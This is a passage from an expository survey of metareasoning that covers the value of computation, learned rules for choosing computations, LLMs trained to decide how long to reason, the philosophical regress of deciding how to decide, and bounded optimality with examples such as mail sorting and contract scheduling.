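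The hybrid also had its own stopping rule and could save unused simulations for later moves, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of choosing what to simulate. The stopping threshold came from calibration games against the same opponent. Early stopping helped most at intermediate budgets. It led to poor moves when there were too few simulations, and the saved simulations added little when there were already very many.

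Other common search rules are closer to the myopic VOC. A* looks for a low-cost path to a goal by extending the partial path with the lowest *g* + *h*, where *g* is the cost so far and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost. Weighted A* uses *g* + *wh* for some weight *w*. Tuisov proves that, once the search has found one solution, weighted A* maximises the myopic VOC under three assumptions: extending a path reveals the best solution along it, the errors in *g* + *wh* have the same distribution for every path, and all extensions require the same amount of computation. The first assumption is the least realistic, because a single extension usually reveals only the next few steps, and much of its value comes from the computations it makes possible.

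### Information that does not help the decision

Another natural rule is to run whichever computation should reduce uncertainty the most. If *Z* is what the agent wants to know, the information gain of a computation is the expected fall in the entropy *H* of its beliefs about *Z*:

$$IG = H(Z) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(Z \mid \text{result})\right]$$

Tuisov proves that the expected fall in entropy from a computation equals its myopic VOC, before costs, if the agent's final task is to state a probability for each possible answer and its penalty is log loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the true answer. The agent does best by stating its actual beliefs, and its expected penalty is then the entropy of those beliefs. An expected fall in entropy therefore lowers the expected penalty by the same amount.

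An agent that has to choose an option is instead penalized by its simple regret, which is the value of the best option minus the value of the one it picks. Under this penalty, information gain can rank computations arbitrarily badly. Tuisov's proof uses an agent that has to guess two hidden bits, *X* and *W*. *X* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, while *W* is 1 with probability *q*, which is below one half. A wrong guess about *X* adds ε/(1 + ε) to the regret, and a wrong guess about *W* adds 1/(1 + ε). The agent can compute either bit, and both computations take equal effort.

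When *q* = 0.1 and ε = 0.002, computing *X* yields one bit of information and computing *W* yields only 0.47 bits, so an agent that maximises information gain computes *X*. Without that computation it would guess *X* wrongly half the time, but each error loses only about 0.002, so the computation is worth about 0.001. Without computing *W*, it would guess 0 and be wrong one time in ten, losing nearly 1 each time, so that computation is worth about 0.1. The agent therefore chooses a computation worth about 1% as much as the other. In general the ratio is ε/(2*q*), which approaches zero as ε does. Similarly, a chess player with two easily winning moves could spend her whole minute working out which is slightly better.

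Tuisov also proves that if the loss depends only on *Z* and never exceeds $L_{\max}$, a computation's myopic value before costs is at most $L_{\max}\sqrt{IG/2}$, where $IG$ is the information gain in nats. An agent can therefore use low information gain to rule out a computation, at least as a last step before choosing, but it can't use high information gain to rank the computations that remain.

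### Learning the rule from practice

Callaway and colleagues train an agent to value computations instead of deriving a formula for it. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, starts from their lower and upper bounds on the value of computing. It estimates the value of a computation *q* as a weighted mixture:

$$\widehat{VOC}(q) = w_1 VOI_1(q) + w_2 VPI + w_3 VPI_{sub}(q) - w_4\, \text{cost}(q)$$

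$VOI_1$ is the myopic improvement, $VPI$ is the value of perfect information, and $VPI_{sub}$ is the value of perfect information about only the facts that *q* bears on, such as the danger to one city. The first three weights add up to 1, but the fourth can exceed 1 to allow for the cost of later computations. A search procedure tries sets of weights on practice problems and keeps the set that earns the most.

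When Callaway and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of $VOI_1$, $VPI$ and the cost to exact values in a stopping problem, the best weights changed with the cost. When the cost was low, the value of perfect information had a larger weight than $VOI_1$. At a cost of 0.1, the best formula was the myopic one. This makes sense because an agent that will run only one computation loses nothing by treating it as its last.

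They then compared rules on a choice among two to five options and on planning problems, where the agent picks a route through a branching tree and can accept a penalty to reveal the reward at any point. The scores are average rewards minus the penalty for computing, and planning scores are given per step of the route.

| Rule | Choice among options | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.660 | too slow for large trees |
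| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic policy | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | not reported |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The deep Q-network, a general-purpose learning method, did worse than the learned weights even though it trained on more than 200,000 practice problems, compared with 10,000 for each set of learned weights. The blinkered policy did slightly better than the learned weights in the choice among options, where each simulation concerns only one option. In planning, one reward can affect many routes, so Callaway and colleagues had to modify the blinkered policy, and the learned weights beat the modified version. On the two smallest tree sizes, where the researchers could calculate the optimal policy, the learned weights reached 98.4% of its score.

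None of these scores includes the time an agent takes to choose its computations. Callaway and colleagues did count this time in their tornado problem, where a manager has 24 hours to simulate the danger to 10 or 30 cities. Choosing a simulation took a few milliseconds, while running one took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Even when they counted each choice as a deliberately high 3.6 seconds, choosing took no more time in total than one simulation, and the learned rule led to better evacuations than spreading the simulations evenly. But an even spread is easy to beat, and the time counted didn't include training. The method also assumes that the agent has an exact model of what its own computations might return.

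### Language models that decide how long to reason

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and each token takes computation. Models often answer hard questions better if they write out a chain of reasoning first. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, used a reward based on VOC to train models to reason only when it helps. For a question *x* with correct answer *y*, a chain of reasoning *z* that is $\ell(z)$ tokens long earns

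$$R(z) = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - 0.1 \log \ell(z)$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. During training the model wrote four chains for each question. The training procedure discarded those with wrong answers, then trained the model on the chain with the highest reward.

The reward measures how much a chain of reasoning helped, which the trainers can calculate only afterwards and only because they have the answer. The model has to learn from such cases when reasoning is likely to help. Because the benefit is measured as a reduction in log loss, the reward can also encourage reasoning that doesn't change the answer. A chain that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.95 adds 0.46 to the reward, enough to offset the penalty for about 100 tokens, even though the model would probably have given that answer anyway.

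The experiments used three small models, Phi-2, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on questions in science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The main comparison was with STaR, a similar training method that selects reasoning chains only for correctness.

| Model | STaR: accuracy, tokens | VOC reward: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 63.2%, 157 | 64.7%, 123 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.9%, 120 | 64.4%, 96 |
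| Mistral-7B | 60.1%, 157 | 60.5%, 114 |

The accuracies are too close to tell apart, so the gain is in tokens. De Sabbata and colleagues also checked whether the models had just learned to write less on every question. They counted a question as easy if Phi-2 could answer it without reasoning. Compared with STaR, the VOC reward shortened Mistral's chains by about two thirds on easy questions and about a sixth on hard ones, so the model adjusted its effort to the question. However, none of the baselines kept only the shortest correct chain, and that rule might have the same effect. On MMLU, a broad exam not used in training, the models used 29% to 55% fewer tokens than with STaR, with similar accuracy.

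This method controls how long a model reasons but doesn't choose among different computations. The Meta-Reasoning Agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) does. Its controller assigns work to other model calls, called workers. In each cycle, the controller assesses the results so far, proposes further computations, evaluates them against the remaining budget and dispatches the chosen work. The model judges the proposals in words, without calculating a VOC.

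Tests compared the Meta-Reasoning Agent with a Direct Control Agent, which uses the same workers but makes each decision in one call, with the full history as input. The tests covered mathematical proofs, visual puzzles, long chains of reasoning and the reconstruction of computer programs. Both agents could use up to 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 for program reconstruction, and the controller's calls counted towards the limit. Each table cell gives the percentage score for direct control, then for the Meta-Reasoning Agent.

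| Model | IMO ProofBench-Advanced | ARC-AGI-2 | LongCoT-mini | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7, 91.3 | 77.5, 84.2 | 53.5, 62.7 | 46.9, 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3, 94.6 | 75.8, 79.2 | 64.7, 65.1 | 63.7, 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0, 80.2 | 77.5, 80.0 | 65.3, 66.5 | 65.3, 67.2 |

The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all twelve comparisons, though some gaps are small and the proof test has only 30 problems. On ProgramBench it also beat two commercial coding agents, Codex (58.0% with GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (65.5% with Opus 4.8).

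More computation could explain much of this. Both agents had a limit of 1,200 calls on ProgramBench, but with GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after about 18% of them, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used roughly 89% or more, about five times as many. With a limit of 400 calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 64.1%, about the same as direct control. With Opus 4.8 at that limit, it scored 56.6% against direct control's 62.7%, probably because the extra control steps used calls that could have gone to the work itself.

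Dahal and colleagues reply that extra calls alone don't help much. With Opus 4.8, raising the limit on direct control increased its use from 376 to 768 calls but added only 2.6 points. Stopping is also a metalevel choice, so an agent that stops too early has chosen its computations badly. But a simpler rule, such as making independent attempts until the budget runs out and then picking the best, might produce the same gain. The comparison with direct control doesn't rule this out, and it also changes the control stages, the memory and the form of the history at once, without matching the number of tokens.

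The agent's judgments of its own work are better evidence of good control. On the proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranking by the controller's verdicts put a correct proof above an incorrect one 88% of the time, counting ties as half. Ranking by the workers' own confidence did so 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The difference was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The agent did worse than direct control on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, apparently because it sometimes kept checking a correct answer and eventually abandoned it.

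Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, study the opposite fault, where an agent reads a whole project before making a two-line edit. Despite the title, their main experiment compares fixed rules in a simulator, with no language model involved. The simulator has 121 editing tasks, and every rule can make an edit once it has read the relevant text. Their rule, E3, estimates how much of the project a task involves, tries the smallest plan that fits the estimate, and widens the search if a check fails. The measure of resource use combines time, tokens, tool calls and files read.

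| Rule | Tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 100% | 122.9 |
| Fixed search-and-edit loop | 66.9% | 17.2 |
| Adaptive retrieval | 100% | 22.1 |
| E3 | 100% | 18.6 |
| Cheapest sufficient plan | 100% | 11.7 |

More computation can't explain this result, since E3 succeeds with less. The 85% saving over reading everything is weak evidence for E3, because Yin and Feng designed that rule as an extreme case. The 16% saving over adaptive retrieval, which reads the files a search turns up and follows their links, is more informative. That saving comes from the easier tasks. On the hardest ones, adaptive retrieval used less computation, because E3 sometimes underestimated what a task needed and had to try again.

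A smaller test ran a live GPT-4o agent on a real software library and used the project's own tests to check its work. Yin and Feng report that the agent read more than it needed, though by less than in the simulator. They also report that E3 was the leanest and fastest of the rules, with a similar success rate. GPT-4o is much older than the models in the Meta-Reasoning Agent tests, so newer agents may behave differently.

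E3 relies heavily on its check. When Yin and Feng removed the step that widens the search after a failure, it solved only 85.1% of the simulated tasks and failed all 18 that looked simpler than they were. An agent can safely start with a low guess if a failed check will reveal the mistake, but if the check passes a wrong edit, the error stays in the program.

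## The regress of deciding how to decide

A rule for choosing computations saves an agent from comparing every possible plan, but someone still has to choose the rule. E3 works only as well as its check, which Yin and Feng had to choose. Hay and colleagues set their Go program's stopping threshold by playing calibration games, so they had to decide how many games to play and against which opponent.

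Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, raises this problem for economic models in which thinking takes effort and the agent uses the best available decision procedure. If the agent chooses actions imperfectly because doing better takes more effort, modellers have to explain why it would choose procedures perfectly. They could let the agent choose a procedure for choosing procedures, but then they have to explain why it makes that choice perfectly.

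### The argument

The regress problem can be stated as an argument with four premises:

1. An agent makes every choice by some procedure, and it could have used a different one.
2. A choice is rational only if the agent chose the procedure behind it, and chose it rationally.
3. No choice can help to justify itself, either directly or through other choices.
4. A bounded reasoner can make only finitely many choices.
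5. Therefore, a bounded reasoner never makes a rational choice.

Premise 2 implies that a rational choice of a chess move requires a rational choice of a method for picking moves, which requires a rational choice of a method for picking that method, and so on. This chain can't loop, by premise 3, so it would have to contain infinitely many choices, which premise 4 rules out.

Many philosophers think an infinite regress refutes whatever leads to it, though others have found regresses inspiring, as Peijnenburg and Wenmackers (2014) note in *Infinite regress in decision theory, philosophy of science, and formal epistemology*. It isn't obvious whether the regress here refutes premise 2 or the idea that limited agents are ever rational.

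The regress argument combines two objections. The first is that each level of deliberation takes time away from the levels below, and since no level is obviously the last, the agent may never act. The second is that wherever the agent stops, it has no reason to trust its top procedure, on which everything below depends.

Either complaint could apply to an agent without the other. If thinking took no time or resources, an agent could deliberate at any number of levels, but it might still have no good reason to trust the procedure at the top. A chess player who always follows one habit spends no time choosing procedures, but by premise 2 none of her moves is rational.

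### How long to spend on method

Suppose a reasoner has 100 seconds for a task. If it starts at once, it completes one unit of work per second. If it first spends *m* seconds on finding a better method, its speed rises to 1 + *m*/20 units per second. Its output is then

$$(100 - m)\left(1 + \frac{m}{20}\right)$$

With no planning the output is 100. It peaks at 180 when *m* = 40, because the reasoner then works for 60 seconds at three times its original speed. With 80 seconds of planning the output is back to 100, and planning for longer than that is worse than not planning. The reasoner doesn't need to find the peak exactly, since planning for between 20 and 60 seconds yields at least 160.

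In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) study this division of time in general. In one of their models, as in the example, speed rises in proportion to planning time. They also consider a reasoner that must finish a fixed job as soon as possible. With the speeds above, the reasoner should plan for about 25 seconds before a job of 100 units, which cuts the total time from 100 seconds to about 69. It should not plan at all for a job of 20 units or fewer.

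Finding the best *m* takes time too. Horvitz and Breese include this in the total:

$$t = t_e + t_m + t_{mm}$$

Here $t_e$ is the time spent executing the solution, $t_m$ is the time spent planning it, and $t_{mm}$ is the time spent working out how to split time between the two. If finding the split takes ten of the 100 seconds, the best achievable output falls from 180 to about 151. If it takes more than about 31 seconds, the reasoner would do better to start work immediately. Guessing 20 seconds for planning yields 160, so calculating the exact split is better only if it takes less than about seven seconds.

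Horvitz and Breese treat $t_{mm}$ as a small constant because they solve the equations in advance, so the reasoner only has to plug a few numbers into a formula. In one of their examples, the value of an answer rises towards 1 with more computation, while each second of delay subtracts 0.04. The ideal computing time is 9.16 seconds, which gives a net value of 0.23. If each second subtracts 0.08 instead, the ideal time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. They allow 0.01 seconds for working out when to stop. In the more urgent case, a reasoner that needed 0.3 seconds for this would end up worse off than if it had never started.

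So the reasoner spends time applying the formula, and its designers spend time deriving it, but the designers' work can serve many problems. Suppose it takes an hour to find the best split for the 100-second task. A reasoner that never planned would complete 3,600 units in that hour. The split gains 80 units on each later task, so it makes up for the lost hour after 45 tasks. Horvitz and Breese similarly assess the value of being able to plan over an agent's whole lifetime, based on how often it meets each kind of problem.

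This is a good answer to the complaint that planning takes time, wherever a ready formula fits. But the formula depends on how fast planning improves the reasoner's speed, which Horvitz and Breese leave to be measured by experiment. If the true speed is 1 + *m*/100, the reasoner does best not to plan at all. A reasoner that still spent 40 seconds planning would complete only 84 units, 16 fewer than if it had started at once. It couldn't detect this error from the formula, because the mistaken rate is one of the formula's inputs.

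### Too many levels

An agent without a formula might decide whether to add another level of deliberation by how well the last one turned out. Suppose it spends most of its resources on one slow computation, then diverts some of them to look for a faster algorithm and soon finds one. The search saves more resources than it used, so the agent designs a procedure for deciding when to look for improvements. That helps too, so it starts to improve this procedure, and then its way of improving it. The agent stands still for so long while doing this that a predator that does no planning catches and eats it.

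The agent could see after each success that the effort had been worthwhile, but it needed to know this in advance. Success at one level is weak evidence about the next.

One reply is that each added level of deciding how to decide usually helps less than the last, while multiplying the computation required. Engineers often use an automatic search to tune the settings of a machine-learning system. The search has its own settings, but few people tune those. If each level tries ten versions of the level below, three levels require 1,000 trials and four require 10,000.

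Suppose the reasoner in the 100-second task can also spend *n* seconds improving how it searches for methods, so that each later second of searching counts as 1 + *n*/20 seconds. The best division is then about 16 seconds on improving the search, 36 on the search itself and 47 on the work. Output rises from 180 to about 204, a gain of 13%, whereas the search alone added 80%. If another level works in the same way, the reasoner does best to spend no time on it.

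With 1,000 seconds the extra level would be worthwhile, so the right number of levels depends on the situation. People have observed diminishing returns in many problems, but nobody has proved that they must hold for the next one. Diminishing returns give an agent a reason to stop, which largely answers the complaint about the time that extra levels take. The agent still relies on its experience of past returns, though, and has to decide how far that experience applies.

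### The procedure that nobody has checked

Everything an agent believes and does falls into two parts. The interior contains whatever the agent has tested against alternatives, using some further procedure. The boundary contains the procedures it uses without having tested them. If a company reviews its projects, and also reviews how it conducts those reviews, its method for the second kind of review is on the boundary. The company could review that method too, but it would need another method to do so, and the new one would then be on the boundary.

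Suppose a chess player examines a sacrifice first because sacrifices have often won her games. She trusts this record because she reviewed the games afterwards, and she reviews them that way because it seemed to help. If someone keeps asking why, she eventually has to say that she is doing her best. Her picture of the situation is also likely to be crudest at that point, because it has to cover all her thinking about chess and she has little time left to work on it.

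Outside experts can help a bounded reasoner only if they know more or have more time, because an assessor with the same limits has a boundary too. If a designer can verify a machine by some method, a machine at least as capable as the designer could apply the same method to itself.

Fast heuristics make the justification complaint worse. Suppose an agent makes snap judgments that take a fifth of a second each, and needs ten seconds to check whether a judgment was reasonable. Checking one hour of snap judgments then takes 50 hours. A slower and more powerful agent could perhaps justify everything the first agent does, but the first agent would fall further behind with every judgment.

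An agent can avoid the backlog by justifying a rule once and then applying it many times. The blinkered policy's precomputed answers work somewhat like this. The agent still has to recognise that a new case is the kind the rule was designed for, and do so as quickly as it applies the rule. A theory that could justify fast thinking from within would therefore have to provide simple, fast rules for recognising such cases.

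Another reply is that an agent can use one general procedure for every decision, including whether to change that procedure, instead of a new procedure for each level. Whatever it learns about making decisions then also improves its decisions about how to decide. This takes less work, since the agent has only one procedure to build and maintain. However, a procedure sophisticated enough to be general consists of many smaller steps, such as choosing which memory to consult next, and the agent can't run the whole procedure at each of these steps.

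A related suggestion is that the levels turn into a loop. If each level improves the program below it, then every level after the first few is a program for improving programs. These levels become so similar that one of them could improve itself as well as the level below. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, do something similar. A compiler can translate its own source code, and using the resulting compiler to translate that code again normally produces the same program.

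Both suggestions deny premise 3, since the procedure now helps to justify itself. This can count in the procedure's favor if applying it to itself could have led the agent to reject it and didn't. But some procedures pass this test too easily, because the rule "keep whatever procedure you have" always supports keeping itself, and a faulty compiler can copy its fault into every new version of itself. A stable loop shows only that the agent has stopped changing its procedure. Better evidence that the procedure is good would come from outside the loop, such as a proof that a fixed procedure will not do much worse over time than its alternatives.

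### Lipman's infinite hierarchy

Lipman also looks for a point at which the levels stop changing, but he starts with infinitely many. He imagines an agent that can take either $100 or a prize written as a formula. The prize might be nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime, and $200 otherwise. The agent is logically uncertain about the prize, so Lipman lets it treat both answers as possible until a computation eliminates one.

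Lipman's construction then proceeds in steps:

- Let $D_0$ be the set of actions, here taking the $100 or the prize. Let $S_0$ be the set of possibilities that the agent considers when it compares them.
- Let $D_1$ be the set of all procedures that use computations about $S_0$ before choosing an action. It includes acting at once.
- The agent may be unsure about these procedures too. It may not know whether its calculator can handle 500 digits. Let $S_1$ represent this further uncertainty.
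- Let $D_2$ add procedures that can also investigate $S_1$. The agent might consult a book of algorithms before it starts to calculate. Then continue to $D_3$, $D_4$ and so on.

Lipman requires only that new options leave the agent's view of the old ones unchanged. The expansion would end if it reached a fixed point, a set of options that already contains every way of investigating the agent's uncertainty about those same options.

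Combining all the finite levels is generally not enough. An agent could run a computation from level 0, then one from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on with no fixed limit. This procedure draws on all the finite levels, so it doesn't belong to any one of them. It is a new option and may bring new uncertainty. Lipman therefore continues the sequence past the finite levels with a level numbered ω, then ω + 1, and so on through the infinite ordinals, which are numbers for positions beyond every finite one.

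He proves that a fixed point always exists if the sequence is long enough. A procedure can combine computations from many levels, but it can produce only a limited number of different histories of results, so it can use only a limited number of computations. Some sequences are so long that no procedure can use computations from levels all the way up. Every procedure available at the end of such a sequence has already appeared at an earlier level, so there are no new procedures to add.

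The proof also assumes a limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can reveal. Without this limit, there would be at least as many computations as sets of possibilities. The options would then always outnumber the possibilities meant to describe the agent's uncertainty about them, and the expansion would never end.

Lipman shows that the finite levels are enough if the agent has a maximum number of steps, and if each computation has finitely many possible results and reveals only finitely many aspects of the agent's uncertainty. Real bounded reasoners plausibly meet all three conditions.

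At the fixed point, the model includes every option for further thought as the agent perceives it. Lipman argues that we must then assume the agent picks whatever seems best to it, since nothing else could explain its choice. So economists can assume without contradiction that a limited agent uses the "optimal" procedure.

The modeller builds the hierarchy, and the agent never has to work through it. The agent acts on what Lipman calls its gut-level view of its options. The regress therefore doesn't force the agent to deliberate forever, which answers the complaint about the effort of deliberation as an objection to economic models. But the result doesn't help an agent decide how long to deliberate. The proof is also nonconstructive, meaning it establishes that a suitable model exists without showing how to build one.

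Lipman's model also doesn't answer the justification complaint, and he didn't intend it to. He takes the agent's perceptions as given and allows them to be totally inaccurate. If the agent is convinced that tea leaves reveal prime numbers, consulting tea leaves may be its optimal procedure. Lipman also notes that no procedure in the model can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure itself, so some uncertainty remains even at the fixed point.

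Even Lipman's claim that people choose what they perceive as best is open to doubt. Someone may stay up for one more game of chess while believing that she should sleep. Lipman could reply that the game must have seemed better to her at the time, but then "seeming best" comes close to meaning whatever she does.

### When it is rational to stop

In daily life, people stop the regress at some finite level, and Lin asks in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* what makes this rational. He answers that a reasoner may stop, without having to prove that stopping is best, once further deliberation about how to decide is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available actions.

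Suppose someone with the 100-second task has settled on 30 seconds of planning, which yields 175 when the maximum is 180. She doesn't know the maximum, but by Lin's standard she may go ahead unless she has a clear reason to expect a large gain from more analysis, such as having just been told that a one-second calculation would double her output.

In *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, Harris (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about agents who don't know which decision rule is correct and may not know how to choose among rules either. He points out that every decision is forced, because at each moment an agent must either decide now or continue to deliberate. The agent therefore can't justify every level before making any choice. Harris's proposal is "when forced, do your best".

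These answers deal well with the complaint about the resources deliberation uses, since they don't require the agent to deliberate when there is no clear benefit. They also conflict with premise 2, because they allow a choice to be rational without a further choice behind it. But the agent judges for itself whether more thought would obviously help, and it may judge badly. A reasoner who has never heard of a much better method sees no obvious benefit in looking for one. She can meet Lin's standard for stopping even if the method she used was poor.

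### Judging each level separately

In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) asks which decision a limited agent faces. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement could be choosing among amounts, among methods for choosing an amount, or among ways to choose a method. He examines two strategies for answering this question before proposing his own.

One strategy uses Herbert Simon's idea that behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Some theorists apply this idea to the regress by finding the best option in a limit like Lipman's and counting lower-level choices as rational if they follow from it. Others look for an action that deliberation at every sufficiently high level would lead to. According to Thorstad, the economist Philippe Mongin found that such an action exists only if the agent's procedure always leads to the same action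 whatever the facts are, which means that the procedure ignores evidence.

Thorstad's main objection uses a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly conclude that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Double-checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a sensible policy for checking will let some mistakes through. If the mistake arose this way, people who judge it by the policy have to call both the quick reasoning and the wrong answer rational, whereas Thorstad thinks only the policy was rational.

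This objection is less decisive than it looks. A rational belief can be false, so a defender of Simon's idea could say that the answer was mistaken but reasonable, given how little the person had at stake. Thorstad observes that people in experiments often withdraw such answers when someone points out the error, but they would probably also withdraw a reasonable belief after learning it was false.

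The other strategy is to weaken the standard, so that an action is rational if it is good enough. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that at some level a person should stop deliberating and satisfice. Thorstad replies that this standard permits a home-seller to turn down extra money that would involve no delay or risk, because the lower price already satisfies her. Thorstad also argues that the standard fails to stop the regress, because a satisficer can deliberate about her aspiration level and order of search, and about how to deliberate about them. Acting without deliberation doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result either.

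Thorstad proposes judging actions and ways of deliberating independently, applying the same demanding standard directly to each. An action or a way of deliberating is rational if no alternative has higher expected utility. For a way of deliberating, expected utility takes into account the time and effort spent deliberating.

Thorstad gives the example of a traveller who books the first hotel room that meets her requirements, including a price of at most $150 and a distance of at most five miles. This saves time and may be the best method available to her. But it leads her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Thorstad concludes that her booking was irrational even though she deliberated rationally.

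Premise 2 is false on this account, because the rationality of a booking doesn't depend on how the traveller chose it. She also doesn't have to solve an infinite series of problems. Thorstad suggests that people face only the first few levels, since they can't meaningfully deliberate at the others. Even if someone could deliberate at the twelfth level, it would probably be rational not to. People may also manage the lower levels without explicit analysis, for example by slowing down when they feel doubt.

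This answers the complaint about effort better than banning deliberation above a fixed level. Each layer of thought has to be worth the effort, and the traveller can act without having examined every layer. But she may be unable to tell whether she has met the standard. She would have to compare the expected utilities of the rooms she never looked at, or of methods she never tried. For the ticket on a digit of pi, she would also need to know whether the standard uses her one-tenth probability or the actual digit.

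So an agent can be rational by Thorstad's standard without being able to show that it is. Some philosophers argue that the regress makes this unavoidable. They claim that at least one norm must apply to all agents, whatever those agents believe about norms. If every norm applied only to agents who accepted it, an agent would need another norm to tell it what to accept. Tarsney defends this claim in *Metanormative Regress*, but denies that it has to hold for basic norms about how to act.

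A norm of this kind can end the chain of justification. Bounded optimality also does this, by judging an agent's entire program at once. But such a norm gives the agent no way to tell whether its own procedure is good. Two chess players may defend their habits with the same arguments and confidence when only one of those habits meets the norm.

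## Choosing a whole program instead of single computations

Russell and Subramanian judge an agent by whether any other program would get better results on the same machine, rather than by whether the agent had a good reason for each computation. These standards can differ. Two chess players, for example, may defend their habits equally well but get very different results over a few hundred games.

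They argue for this standard because programs generate both actions and computations, and designers control only the program. If no program could choose the best computation at every step within the time available, it makes little sense to fault a program for failing to do so.

### The definition

Let *M* be a machine with a fixed speed and memory, and let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the finite set of programs that it can run. Running a program *l* in an environment produces a history of events, and the designer's utility function assigns that history a number. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the average of these numbers over the possible environments $\mathbf{E}$, weighted by their probabilities. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

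$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

The definition of perfect rationality has the same form, but it takes the maximum over every possible way of responding to events, including responses that no program on *M* could produce in time. Bounded optimality leaves those responses out, so at least one program always meets the standard.

For example, a computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a tiny fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected score under tournament rules. A program that searches every game to its end would lose on time, so it is not one of the best.

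Suppose the chess player spends six seconds on a useless line when another would have changed her mind. Russell and Subramanian find it hard to see how she could justify that choice on its own, since a better computation was available. Under bounded optimality she doesn't have to, because a habit that picked the better line here might pick worse ones in other positions, or take so long to pick that she had less time to analyse. The time spent choosing computations comes off the same clock as everything else, so it already affects the program's score. The program doesn't need to calculate a VOC or even represent its utility function.

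### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with an automated mail sorter, which reads the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The machine has several neural networks for reading addresses, and the more accurate ones take longer. A program is a fixed order for running them. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the answer of the most accurate network that has finished.

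If the designer knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, the best program runs a single network, the most accurate one that can finish in time. One network is also best if there is no deadline but each second of computation lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount. When the arrival time is uncertain, running several networks in sequence can be better.

Suppose a fast network takes one second and reads 40% of addresses correctly, while a slow one takes five seconds and reads 80%. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and an unread letter scores zero. The fast network alone has an expected score of 0.36 and the slow one 0.40. If the machine runs the fast network and then the slow one, it has the fast answer after one second and the slow answer after six, for an expected score of

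$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.52$$

If the next letter arrives after 5.5 seconds, running the fast network first was a mistake, because the slow network would have finished if it had run first. The designer can still defend the program, because every other program for these two networks has a lower average score.

In a simulation, Russell and Subramanian built the best sequence from 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Both the sequence and the best single network peaked at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. Russell and Subramanian took the networks' accuracies from an assumed formula, so the 7% illustrates the method and doesn't measure what a real sorter would gain.

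They also prove that at least one of the best sequences runs the networks in order of increasing accuracy. With 40 networks to choose from, this still leaves about a trillion sequences, but their method builds the best one from shorter ones in roughly a million steps. The designer does this work once, before the machine sorts any mail.

### Allowing for a faster machine

A small change in a machine's speed or memory can change which of its programs is best, so results about strict bounded optimality may apply to only one machine. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem with ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do the same for agents. A program *l* has asymptotic bounded optimality if there are numbers *k* and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program *l′* and every $n > n_0$,

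$$V^{*}(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \geq V^{*}(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

Here *kM* is a version of the machine that runs *k* times faster, *n* measures how complex the environment is, and $V^{*}$ is the program's lowest value in any environment of that complexity. In sufficiently complex environments, the program's lowest value on the faster machine is at least as high as any other program's lowest value on the original machine. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs control their own running time and the environment's deadlines are fixed.

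This guarantee weakens as *k* grows, but Russell and Subramanian would be happy with such a program for any nontrivial machine and environment "unless *k* were enormous".

### When the deadline is unknown

A contract algorithm must be given its time limit in advance, and may return nothing useful if interrupted before then. In 1991 Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to use one when the deadline is unknown. The agent runs the algorithm with a limit of one second, then restarts it with limits of two, four, eight seconds and so on. When interrupted, the agent uses the answer from the longest finished run.

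The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends. Suppose the run with limit $2^{i+1}$ is about to finish. The time used so far is almost

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{i+1} = 2^{i+2} - 1$$

and the longest finished run took $2^i$. The first number is just under four times the second. So as long as the first run has finished, the agent always has an answer from a run that lasted at least a quarter of the time used. Part of the loss comes from the earlier, shorter runs, and part from the unfinished one.

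Doubling has a lower worst-case factor than any other constant growth rate. If each limit is *b* times the last, the same calculation gives a worst-case factor that approaches $b^2/(b-1)$. This is lowest at *b* = 2, where it equals 4, and it is 4.5 at both *b* = 1.5 and *b* = 3. The calculation covers only schedules with a constant growth rate, but Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) state in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* that no schedule of any kind has a factor below 4, and prove that only doubling schedules reach it.

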